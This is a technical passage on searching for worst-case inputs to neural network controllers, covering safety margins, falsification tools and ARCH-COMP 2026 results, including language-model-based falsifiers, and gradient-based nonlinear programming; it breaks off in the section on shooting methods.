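# Finding worst-case inputs to neural controllers with global optimisation and nonlinear programming

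## The search for a worst-case input as an optimisation problem

A neural controller is a trained neural network that steers a physical or simulated system. It takes measurements of the system's state, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, and returns a control action, such as an acceleration. Engineers train some of these networks to imitate a slower conventional controller, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes in simulation. The result is a formula with hundreds or thousands of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether some rare combination of speed and distance will make the controller crash the car.

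One way to find out whether a neural controller can fail is to search for the worst case. We choose a quantity that measures how far the system stays from failure, then search the allowed starting conditions and disturbances for those that minimise it. This turns a question about safety into an optimisation problem. Methods range from running many simulations to exhaustive searches that end in a proof, and they differ a good deal in what it means when they find no failure.

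### A cruise controller

ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools, keeps a set of test problems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the twelve in current use. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In one problem, an adaptive cruise controller controls a car (the "ego" car) that is following a lead car when the lead car suddenly brakes.

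The *plant*, meaning the system under control, consists of both cars. Each has a position $p$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, which obey

$$\dot p = v,\qquad \dot v = a,\qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

A dot marks a rate of change, $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration, and the last term is air drag. The actual acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second. The lead car's commanded acceleration stays at −2, while the ego car's comes from a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The network's inputs are the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed between the two cars.

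Every 0.1 s the network receives a new measurement and issues a new command. The cars then move, and the next measurement reflects the effect of that command. The controller and plant, linked in this way, form the *closed loop*. The *horizon*, the length of time over which behaviour counts, is 5 s, or 50 commands.

Taking the units as metres and seconds, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The ego car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and neither car is accelerating. From then on, the ego car must keep a distance of at least $10 + 1.4\,v_{ego}$. The states that break this rule make up the *unsafe set*. The required distance at 30 m/s is 52 m, and the cars start 79 to 100 m apart, so they have at least 26 m to spare at the start. The rule is much stricter than avoiding a collision, because a car following 51 m behind at 30 m/s breaks it.

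### The problem written out

The metres to spare are an example of a *safety margin*, a number measuring how far a trajectory stays from violating the requirement. Negative means violated. (The literature on simulation-based testing calls the same quantity robustness.) For a single state of the cruise-control system it is

$$m = (p_{lead} - p_{ego}) - (10 + 1.4\,v_{ego}),$$

and for a whole trajectory it is the smallest value that $m$ takes along the way.

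Most optimisation methods work in discrete steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, convert the benchmark by adding 0.1 times the current rate of change to the state, 50 times over. Write $x_t$ for the full state at step $t$ (six numbers in this case), $u_t$ for the control action and $w_t$ for any outside disturbance. The search for the worst case is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
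\text{minimise over } x_0, w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}:\quad & \min_{0\le t\le T}\; m(x_t)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),\\
& u_t = \mathrm{network}(x_t),\\
& x_0 \in I,\quad w_t \in W,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $f$ is the plant's rule for one step, $T$ is the number of steps, and $I$ and $W$ are the allowed initial states and disturbances. The cruise-control benchmark has no disturbances, and both accelerations start at zero, so the search runs over just four numbers: two positions and two speeds. The 50 commands and 50 later states all follow from those four.

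Any choice of $x_0$ and $w$ that gives a negative margin is a *counterexample*, a specific case in which the requirement fails. *Falsification* is the search for a counterexample, usually by running simulations, without trying to prove that none exists. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) states the problem more compactly, as minimising a cost over sequences of disturbances. It treats the dynamics and the network as part of a simulator that the search can run without needing access to its internals.

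Requirements with several parts need a rule for combining margins. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when their horizontal separation $d_h$ is less than 500 feet and their vertical separation $d_v$ is less than 100 feet at the same moment. Either separation is enough for safety, so the margin is the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$. When several conditions must all hold, the margin is the smallest of theirs. Only the sign of the combined margin determines whether the system is safe, but its size guides the search. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the margin. For example, a margin that mixes feet with radians may respond almost entirely to one of them.

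### What the search may vary

The answer depends heavily on which quantities the search can vary. These usually include at least the initial state. They can also include disturbances, which need not be random noise. In VerticalCAS, another of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot then picks an acceleration from a short list. Sasaki and colleagues report results for an aircraft that starts with a vertical rate of −22.5 ft/s. If the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, two tools (CORA and CROWN-Reach) prove that the aircraft stays out of the near-collision zone. With the same networks, both tools find a violation if the pilot always takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

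The search also depends on whether a disturbance can change over time. One benchmark, a small wheeled vehicle, adds an error of up to 0.0001 to the vehicle's acceleration. The tool JuliaReach treats that error as an unknown constant, which adds one variable to the search. Letting the error take a new value at each of the 50 control steps adds 50 variables. The time-varying version includes every constant error, so its worst margin cannot be higher.

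Sensor error enters at a different point, between the plant and the network, so the control is $u_t = \mathrm{network}(x_t + e_t)$ for some bounded error $e_t$. The controller acts on a slightly wrong reading of the car's true state. Cameras are harder to describe this way, because nobody can write down the set of all images that a given scene might produce. For an emergency braking system, Akinwande and colleagues use a model in which a generative network replaces the camera. Its inputs are the true distance and four other numbers, each at most 0.01 in size and redrawn at every control step. The worst-case search can vary those four numbers like any other disturbance.

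### Asking about the network alone

If we leave out the plant, a much simpler question is what outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. Researchers call this an *open-loop* question, and a separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers these.

The best-known open-loop questions about a controller concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored turn advice in a very large table, which a later proposal compressed into 45 small networks. A typical property to verify is that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Verifying this property does not show whether the turn is sharp enough, whether it comes in time, or whether the next command a second later undoes it.

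Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed-loop system instead. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the controller. They still found starting states that lead to near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute of computing, and confirmed them by replaying them on the original networks. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks' commands turned it back into danger. Checking single commands could not have established whether the system was safe, because the failure depends on how a sequence of commands combines with the motion of both aircraft.

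A network can also violate an open-loop property without causing a failure in the closed loop. The violation may occur in a state that the closed loop never reaches, or it may be a single bad command that the next ten commands correct. An open-loop counterexample is therefore a reason to test the closed loop, since only that test can show whether the fault matters.

### A running example

The cruise controller is too large to work through by hand. The following invented system is small enough for every method to solve on paper, and it has one nasty feature. The state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, the horizon is one step, and there are no disturbances. The plant is

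$$x^+ = x + u,$$

where $x^+$ is the next state. The system is unsafe when $x^+$ is at least 1. The controller is

$$u = -0.5x + b(x),$$
$$b(x) = 100\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.70) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.71) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.72)].$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is among the most common building blocks of neural networks, and the cruise controller's neurons are ReLUs. Since $x$ is never negative in this example, $x$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the whole controller is a network with four ReLU neurons.

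Substituting the controller into the plant gives $x^+ = 0.5x + b(x)$. The term $b$ is zero except between 0.70 and 0.72, where the three ReLUs combine into a spike of height 1. Outside that interval, the controller halves the state. The safety margin is $1 - x^+$, and a margin of zero is a failure because the boundary counts as unsafe.

| $x$ | $b(x)$ | $x^+$ | margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
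| 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 1.355 | −0.355 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst case is $x = 0.71$, where $x^+$ reaches 1.355. The unsafe initial states run from about 0.7065 to 0.7136, which is 0.7% of the allowed range. Failures in real controllers can be far rarer. When Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, about 17 on average ended in a near-collision.

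### Why the problem is nonconvex

Minimisation is comparatively easy when the problem is *convex*. A problem is convex if the line segment between any two points in the allowed set stays inside the set, and the graph of the objective never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. In that case, a search that keeps going downhill until it can go no further ends at a global minimum.

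The running example fails this test. At $x = 0.71$ the margin is −0.355 and at $x = 1$ it is 0.5, so the line between them passes through 0.0725 at the halfway point, $x = 0.855$. The actual margin there is 0.5725, far above the line. The problem has two low points. The state $x = 1$ is a *local optimum*, a point that no nearby point improves on. Any small step to the left raises the margin. The *global optimum*, the best value over the whole allowed set (here, the lowest margin), is at 0.71. A downhill search that ends at $x = 1$ returns a margin of 0.5, which looks safe, and misses the spike.

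In larger systems the nonconvexity has several sources. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network computes a different linear function for each pattern of on and off. The cruise controller has 100 ReLUs and acts 50 times within the horizon, which makes 5,000 such switches. The plant adds curvature, such as the squared speed in the drag term or the sines and cosines of a turning vehicle. Sometimes the behaviour also jumps. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −π to π, and they consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

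Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that the open-loop problem would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, if the network had no ReLUs. The ReLUs make it NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the problem's size. The closed-loop problem contains the open-loop one and applies the network again at every step.

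### Bounds from two sides

The exact worst-case margin is often too hard to compute, but bounds on it are easier to get. Evaluating any input gives an upper bound. In the running example, $x = 0.5$ leads to $x^+ = 0.25$ and a margin of 0.75, so the worst-case margin is at most 0.75. Evaluating more inputs can only lower this bound. It cannot give a lower bound, however many of the inputs are safe, because the margin may be smaller at inputs that haven't been evaluated.

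A lower bound requires a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows every true behaviour and some false ones. Its minimum can be lower than the true minimum but never higher. A crude relaxation of the running example treats the three ReLUs in $b$ as independent, although they all depend on the same $x$. The first can then be as large as 0.30 and the third as large as 0.28 while the second is 0. That would make $b$ as large as 58 and $x^+$ as large as 58.5, so the margin is at least −57.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, and much of the work in exact methods goes into finding tighter ones.

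The *optimality gap* is the difference between the worst value found so far and the proven bound. Here it is 0.75 − (−57.5) = 58.25. A global search narrows the gap by finding worse values and tightening the bound. Bunel and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly splits the problem into parts, bounds each part, and stops when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance.

The search can settle whether the system is safe without closing the gap. It has a counterexample as soon as one evaluated input has a negative margin. If the lower bound rises above zero, it has a *certificate*, a proof that no allowed input violates the requirement in the model examined. If the lower bound is negative and every input evaluated so far is safe, the question stays open. Closing the gap completely also determines how bad the worst failure is, or how much margin a safe system has.

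All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the cruise controller keeps the required distance, although one of them, immrax, analysed a version in which the network acts continuously instead of every 0.1 s. Each tool computes a set that is guaranteed to contain the *reachable set*, which is all the states that the closed loop can be in at a given time, starting from the allowed initial states. It then checks that this larger set contains no unsafe states.

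A method is *sound* if it never declares a system safe when its model is unsafe. The four tools aim for soundness by always overestimating the set of states the system can reach, so they sometimes cannot decide whether it is safe. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulations show no problem, but CORA's computed set grows so large over time that it cannot be used to prove safety, and JuliaReach succeeds only from a smaller set of starting states. Counterexamples found by random simulation are real, but anyone who reads "no failure found" as "safe" is using simulation as an unsound verifier. Bunel and colleagues similarly call a method unsound if it can only show that false properties are false.

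A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a counterexample or a certificate. In the running example, a complete method finds the spike, however narrow, or proves that there is none. This can take a very long time, because in the worst case the number of on-off patterns to examine doubles with every ReLU.

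## Falsification by simulation and sampling

The most direct way to look for a failure is to simulate the closed loop, measure the safety margin, and use the result to choose the next simulation. Falsification tools automate this. They treat the controller and plant together as a *black box*, using only the inputs they supply and the resulting trajectories.

### The falsification loop

Most tools share the loop that Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, write out as a short algorithm:

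1. Describe the input by a fixed list of numbers.
2. Simulate the closed loop with that input.
3. Compute the safety margin of the resulting trajectory.
4. If the margin is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise choose new numbers, using the inputs and margins seen so far, and simulate again until the budget runs out.

Step 1 is harder when the input is a signal that varies over time. A driver can press the throttle differently at every instant, and no search can vary infinitely many values. The search therefore sets the signal only at a few *control points*, and the tool fills in the rest, either by holding each value until the next point or by drawing a curve through the points. For a car benchmark, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven control points for the throttle and three for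 the brake, so the search chooses ten numbers for 50 seconds of driving.

The right number of control points is hard to guess. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that too many make the space too large to search well, while too few can rule out the signal shape that causes the failure. Their tool starts with a coarse grid and refines it during the search.

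The input format can matter more than the search method. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the competition's falsification category under two sets of rules, one that lets each team choose its own input format and one in which the organisers fix it. On a requirement about gear changes, plain random search found a violation in one of ten trials with the team's own format and in all ten with the fixed format, where it needed 20.5 simulations on average.

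### Turning a requirement into a margin

Step 3 needs a requirement that a program can convert into a number. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is the usual notation. It builds formulas from inequalities such as $speed < 120$, using "not", "and", "or" and two operators for time. The formula $\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("always") requires $\varphi$ to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$ time units from now, and $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("eventually") requires it to hold at some moment in that window.

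Each part of a formula has its own rule for the margin:

- for an inequality, the distance to the threshold, such as $120 - speed$;
- for "not", the same number with its sign reversed;
- for "and", the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" the larger;
- for "always", the smallest margin in the window, and for "eventually" the largest.

The cruise controller's rule, for example, is an "always" over 5 seconds.

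Nested operators are less obvious. Suppose a controller must keep bringing an error $e$ back below 0.1, so that from any step between 0 and 3 the error is below 0.1 within the next two steps:

$$\Box_{[0,3]}\,\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,(e < 0.1).$$

Take this invented trace:

| step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| $0.1 - e$ | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

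"Eventually" takes the largest value of $0.1 - e$ among the current step and the next two, which gives 0.04 at steps 0, 1 and 2, and 0.07 at step 3. "Always" then takes the smallest of these four values, so the margin is 0.04 and the trace passes. This margin comes from the error of 0.06 at step 2. If that error were 0.11, the margin would be −0.01 and the trace would be a counterexample. Raising the error at step 0 from 0.50 to 5.0 would not change the margin.

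The margin is hard to minimise because it depends on one moment. It has kinks wherever a different moment becomes the deciding one, and it can be flat. Deshmukh and colleagues describe "plateaus" with narrow valleys, which appear when a requirement depends on on-off conditions inside the model. On a plateau, every nearby input has the same margin, so the search has no direction to follow.

### Choosing the next input

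*Uniform random search* draws each input independently of past results. It assumes nothing about the margin, and its success depends only on what share of the inputs fail. In the running example, the unsafe initial states fill 0.71% of the range, so random search needs about 141 simulations on average to find one. A search of 100 simulations misses them about half the time, while a search of 1,500 almost never does. If the spike were a hundred times narrower, 1,500 simulations would hit it in about one run out of ten. In the aircraft encounters that Bak and Tran simulated, about 17 in 1.5 million were near-collisions, so 1,500 simulations would have less than a 2% chance of finding one.

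A *local search* tries small changes to the current input and keeps those that lower the margin. Outside the spike, the running example's margin falls steadily as $x$ grows, so the search moves to the right. Starting at 0.5 with steps of 0.05, it skips the spike when it moves from 0.70 to 0.75, and stops at the local optimum, $x = 1$. With steps of 0.002 it enters the spike and finds a failure at 0.708, but only after 104 moves, each requiring at least one simulation, which is hardly better than random search. From a start at 0.8 it goes to $x = 1$ with either step size, because the slope outside the spike gives no information about where the spike is.

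*Simulated annealing* lets a local search climb out of such dead ends. It always accepts a lower margin, and accepts one that is higher by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ falls during the search. Moving from $x = 1$ back to 0.75 raises the margin by 0.125. At $\tau = 0.1$ the search accepts that move 29% of the time, and at $\tau = 0.01$ about four times in a million. The method works if the search can cross the barriers between low points before it cools. For the experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the researchers picked requirements that simulated annealing violated in 55% to 90% of 1,000 runs. A single run missed an existing failure between 10% and 45% of the time. They took 300 iterations without improvement as a sign of a local minimum, but a search at the global minimum would also stall.

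CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a Gaussian distribution and ranks them by their results. It then moves the distribution towards the best inputs and stretches it along the directions that improved the results. It relies on good inputs lying near better ones, and works well when variables interact.

When each simulation is slow, it can be worth using more computation to choose the next input. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical surface, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins seen so far. The surface predicts the margin at untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. The next input is one where the prediction is low or the uncertainty high. The fit assumes that similar inputs have similar margins, so the surface misses a narrow spike between two samples. The competition entry ConBO-LS works this way after an opening 100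 samples. Part-X, from the same team, divides the input space into regions and fits a separate surface in each, which requires the margin to be continuous only locally. ARIsTEO approximates the system itself. It fits a fast substitute model to a few simulations, searches that model for failures and replays them on the original system. If a replay is safe, it refits the substitute and searches again.

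*Tree search* treats the input as a series of decisions and runs more simulations on the branches that look promising, while still occasionally visiting the others. In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search*, Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues start with coarse choices of input and move to finer ones. Their method doesn't build a model of the system, and they report results comparable to or better than those of existing techniques. The approach relies on coarse choices being a fair guide to the finer ones below them.

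In *reinforcement learning*, a second network is trained as the adversary. It observes the system and chooses the input at each step, and it is rewarded for bringing a violation closer. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) use it to find driving manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash. CRLFal, which first entered the competition in 2026, scores each partial trajectory by how much it contributes to a violation, so the network gets feedback before the simulation ends. This helps if what the network learns in one simulation applies to the next. On a requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, CRLFal succeeded in all ten trials after an average of 30.7 simulations. Random search failed in all ten, with 1,500 simulations per trial. The violation needs high throttle for many seconds in a row, which independent random draws rarely produce.

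GLLMPro, the other newcomer, uses a language model to propose inputs. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the margins of earlier tests, and GPT-5 returns up to eight candidate inputs at a time. A filter removes malformed and repeated candidates before they use any of the simulation budget. Unlike the other methods, GLLMPro can use the meanings of words such as "throttle".

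### The scale problem

Researchers call the tendency of large quantities to dominate a combined margin the *scale problem*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The formula is an "or" inside an "always", so its margin is

$$\min_{t\in[0,30]}\ \max\big(4000 - rpm(t),\ speed(t) - 20\big).$$

At 3,000 rpm and a car speed of 25, the two terms are 1,000 and 5, so the maximum is 1,000. Slowing the car to 21 brings it closer to a violation but leaves the margin at 1,000. The car's speed has no effect on the margin until the engine is within a few rpm of the threshold. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make this problem worse, because the threshold would become 240,000 even though the car and the requirement are the same.

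Replacing minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as products and sums, does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues instead have the search work on one part of the formula at a time. They treat the choice of part as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each part of the formula is a machine, and its reward is the search's progress in lowering that part's margin, relative to that part's own scale. In their experiments, changing the units then made almost no difference. In a related approach, the tool ForeSee computes a numerical margin for one chosen part and only true or false for the rest, so it never compares quantities in different units. A tree search over the formula chooses the part, and CMA-ES does the numerical search.

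### Results on neural controllers in 2026

Two of the competition's systems have neural controllers. One controller holds a levitating magnet at a reference position, which the search may vary between 1 and 3 over 40 time units. Under the fixed format, the reference takes three constant values, so the search chooses only three numbers. The basic requirement, NN, allows an error of $0.005 + \beta\,|Ref|$ with $\beta = 0.03$, where $Ref$ is the reference position. Whenever the error exceeds this tolerance, the magnet must return within it in at most 2 time units and stay there for 1. Raising $\beta$ to 0.04 widens the tolerance at $Ref = 2$ from 0.065 to 0.085, which makes violations rarer. A third requirement, NNx, keeps the reference near 2 and requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 and then settle.

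The other system is a steam condenser (SC) with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 of 35 seconds. The search varies one input between 3.99 and 4.01.

Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial, except that CRLFal stopped at 100, Part-X could use 2,000, and ConBO-LS shared 1,500 among all the requirements of a model. The teams ran their tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found. The organisers then replayed these inputs to check that they were within the allowed range and violated the requirement. Their checker did not confirm ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's results on the magnet.

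The table shows how many of the ten trials succeeded and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in the successful trials. A dash means no result.

| Tool | NN, free format | NN, fixed | β = 0.04, free | β = 0.04, fixed | NNx, free | NNx, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | – | – | – | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) | 0 | 10 (141.5) |
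| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) | 0 | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) | 0 | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) | – | – |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| Part-X | 10 (15.2) | 10 (145.8) | – | – | – | 10 (190.7) |

With the fixed format, where every tool searches the same space, all six guided methods needed fewer simulations than random search on NN. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the number of random draws before a first success has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over ten trials can easily be off by a third. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between ATheNA's 53 simulations and random search's 277, but it might explain the smaller gap for GLLMPro, which needed 158. ATheNA also used a hint that its team wrote after studying the model. It runs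 simulated annealing on a mixture of this hint and the computed margin, and for the magnet the hint has 80% of the weight.

On NNx, a requirement with three parts, four of the guided methods succeeded every time in the fixed format, while random search succeeded eight times out of ten. ForeSee, also a guided method, never succeeded, even though it was built to solve the scale problem.

In the free format, random search beat most of its rivals on NN. Only Part-X succeeded in every trial with fewer simulations. ARIsTEO had a low mean but failed in seven trials. The teams chose their own input formats, so the results reflect those choices as well as the search methods. About one in 39 of the random baseline's inputs caused a failure. At that rate, ConBO-LS's first 100 samples would include a failure more than nine times out of ten, yet it needed 367 simulations on average. Failures were probably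 much rarer among the smooth curves it searched.

The β = 0.04 variant has no random-search baseline in either format, so we cannot tell whether guidance helped. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random search as failing in the free format on this requirement, NNx and the condenser. However, they take their figures from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, in which Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody ran random search in those cases.

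No tool found a violation of the condenser requirement in the 2026 competition. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee, ConBO-LS and Part-X tried both formats, and FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model of the system, tried the free one. Ten failed trials at 1,500 simulations each come to 15,000 simulations. FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, showed in the 2025 competition that the requirement can fail. It found a violation in all ten free-format trials, after 45.1 simulations on average. It also found a violation of the β = 0.04 requirement in all ten trials, after 30.9 simulations on average.

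FReaK also fits a substitute model, but its model's equations are linear after a change of variables. It can therefore compute the model's reachable set and use an exact solver to find the trajectory with the lowest margin, which it then tries on the real system. FReaK found the condenser's failures by calculating where to look, so the condenser is also a natural test for methods that follow gradients through the closed loop.

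### How much a language model adds

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a language model more closely, using the free input format. Their LLM-Falsifier requests one input at a time and keeps the ten latest results in the prompt. Besides the margin, the prompt contains the signal names, sampled outputs and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the margin (step 2 in the trace above). With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per trial, it came first or tied for first against the tools of the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, its first input was a counterexample in every trial.

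Much of this comes from the signal names. On the car's speed limit, a smaller model given only numbered inputs and margins succeeded in nine trials out of ten, after 25.2 simulations on average. With the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" in the prompt, it succeeded in all ten, after 1.4 simulations on average. An open-weight model produced the reasoning "Use high throttle 100, low brake 0" before any simulation ran.

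LLM-Falsifier has no such shortcut for the neural controllers, because general knowledge about magnets is not enough to predict at which reference positions a trained network is slow to settle. It violated NN in one trial out of ten, on the 97th simulation, whereas random search succeeded in all ten after about 39. LLM-Falsifier never violated β = 0.04 or the condenser requirement. The limit of 100 simulations also puts it at a disadvantage, since GLLMPro needed 158 and 170 on average to succeed on the magnet in the fixed format.

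LLM-Falsifier violated the NNx requirement on the first attempt every time, while FReaK had needed 192 simulations. This apparent exception probably arises because some very regular input, such as the middle of every range, breaks the requirement, and a language model readily writes down such an input while a random sampler almost never does. The result doesn't seem to depend on knowing the requirement, since the smaller model did the same with the bare prompt, which left it out.

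Each proposal took gpt-5-mini about 82 seconds on the car benchmark, so the method is useful mainly when simulations are slow. Both language-model tools used models from 2025. Among the models that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared, the larger model with more reasoning usually did better, and newer models may well improve on these figures.

### What only a simulator can handle

The main argument for falsification is that it needs only a program that runs, whereas a proof needs equations for the plant and the network in a form that a solver accepts. Deshmukh and colleagues work with industrial control models full of mode switches and discontinuous behaviour. They note that verification is undecidable even for simple systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Their tool still found violations in an early prototype of an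 industrial-sized powertrain controller. The competition's F-16 benchmark combines 16 continuous variables with a state machine that directs the aircraft's manoeuvres. ConBO-LS found a ground collision there in all ten trials, after 123 simulations on average.

A counterexample also requires no trust in the method that found it, since anyone with the simulator can replay it. An unsuccessful search establishes much less. On the cruise controller, which the verification tools proved safe, the loop would use up its budget and return the smallest margin it had seen, which is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. Drawing conclusions about the chance of failure from that margin requires further assumptions about how the search drew its samples.

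## Nonlinear programming: following gradients through the closed loop

A black-box search gets one number, the margin, from each simulation. If the plant and the network are available as equations or differentiable code, a single simulation can also give the rate at which the margin changes with each initial state and each disturbance. These rates form the *gradient*, and a small enough step against it lowers the margin. Nonlinear programming is the family of methods that search this way while respecting constraints.

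### What a solver means by "optimal"

A *nonlinear program* is an optimisation problem whose objective or constraints may be curved:

$$\text{minimise } F(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(z)\le 0,\quad h_j(z)=0.$$

In the worst-case search, $F$ is the margin. The inequalities keep the initial state and disturbances inside their allowed sets, and the equalities are the equations of the plant and the network.

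If the functions are smooth and the constraints meet a mild regularity condition, every local optimum satisfies the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*. Besides obeying the constraints, the point must have numbers $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_j$, called multipliers, with

$$\nabla F+\sum_i \mu_i\nabla g_i+\sum_j\lambda_j\nabla h_j=0,\qquad \mu_i\ge 0,\qquad \mu_i\,g_i(z)=0.$$

The first equation means that constraints block every direction in which $F$ would still decrease. The last means that only constraints holding with equality can block a direction.

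In the running example, the margin near $x=1$ is $1-0.5x$, which has slope −0.5. The bound $x-1\le 0$ has slope 1, so $\mu=0.5$ satisfies the conditions. At $x=0$, the bound $-x\le 0$ has slope −1, so $\mu$ would have to be −0.5, but the conditions don't allow negative values. Moving right from 0 lowers the margin, so $x=0$ is not a minimum.

When a solver of this kind reports an "optimal solution", it has only found a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. That point may not be a local optimum, and even if it is, there may be better points elsewhere in the allowed set. For example, if we minimise $-z^2$ between −1 and 1, the point $z=0$ satisfies the conditions with all multipliers zero, although $-z^2$ is largest there.

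### The gradient through plant and network

Write $N$ for the network, so that one step of the closed loop is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,N(x_t),w_t)$. A small change in $x_t$ changes $x_{t+1}$ by that change multiplied by a matrix $A_t$, and a small change in $w_t$ acts through a matrix $B_t$:

$$A_t=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial x},\qquad B_t=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}.$$

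The first term of $A_t$ is the plant's direct response, and the second is the effect of the controller's reaction. In the running example, the terms are 1 and −0.5 outside the spike, so $A_t = 0.5$. On the rising side of the spike, the second term is 99.5, so $A_t = 100.5$.

The margin of a trajectory comes from a single step, the critical time $t^*$. The chain rule starts there and works backwards:

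$$\lambda_{t^*}=\nabla m(x_{t^*}),\qquad \lambda_t=A_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}.$$

The gradient of the margin is then $\lambda_0$ for the initial state and $B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}$ for the disturbance at step $t$. A sensor error $e_t$ acts only through the network, so its gradient is $\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial N}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}$. Disturbances from $t^*$ onwards have a gradient of zero because they come too late to affect the margin.

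One forward simulation and one backward pass give the whole gradient, however many disturbances there are. Estimating it by nudging each variable in turn would take an extra simulation per variable. Neural network training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. The $\lambda_t$ are also the KKT multipliers of the dynamics equations.

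### Shooting and collocation

In *single shooting*, only the initial state and disturbances are variables, and the solver simulates from the start each time it changes them. The cruise-control problem then has four variables. Every point the solver visits gives a real trajectory of the model, so any point with a negative margin is immediately a counterexample.

Over long horizons, the gradient can become very large or very small because it contains a product of all the matrices $A_t$. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5, then 50 steps multiply it by about 640 million. Changing the initial state by $10^{-9}$ then moves the final state by about 0.64, and the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. If each step halves a deviation, as in the running example outside the spike, the factor after 50 steps is about $10^{-15}$, and the initial state seems to have no effect.

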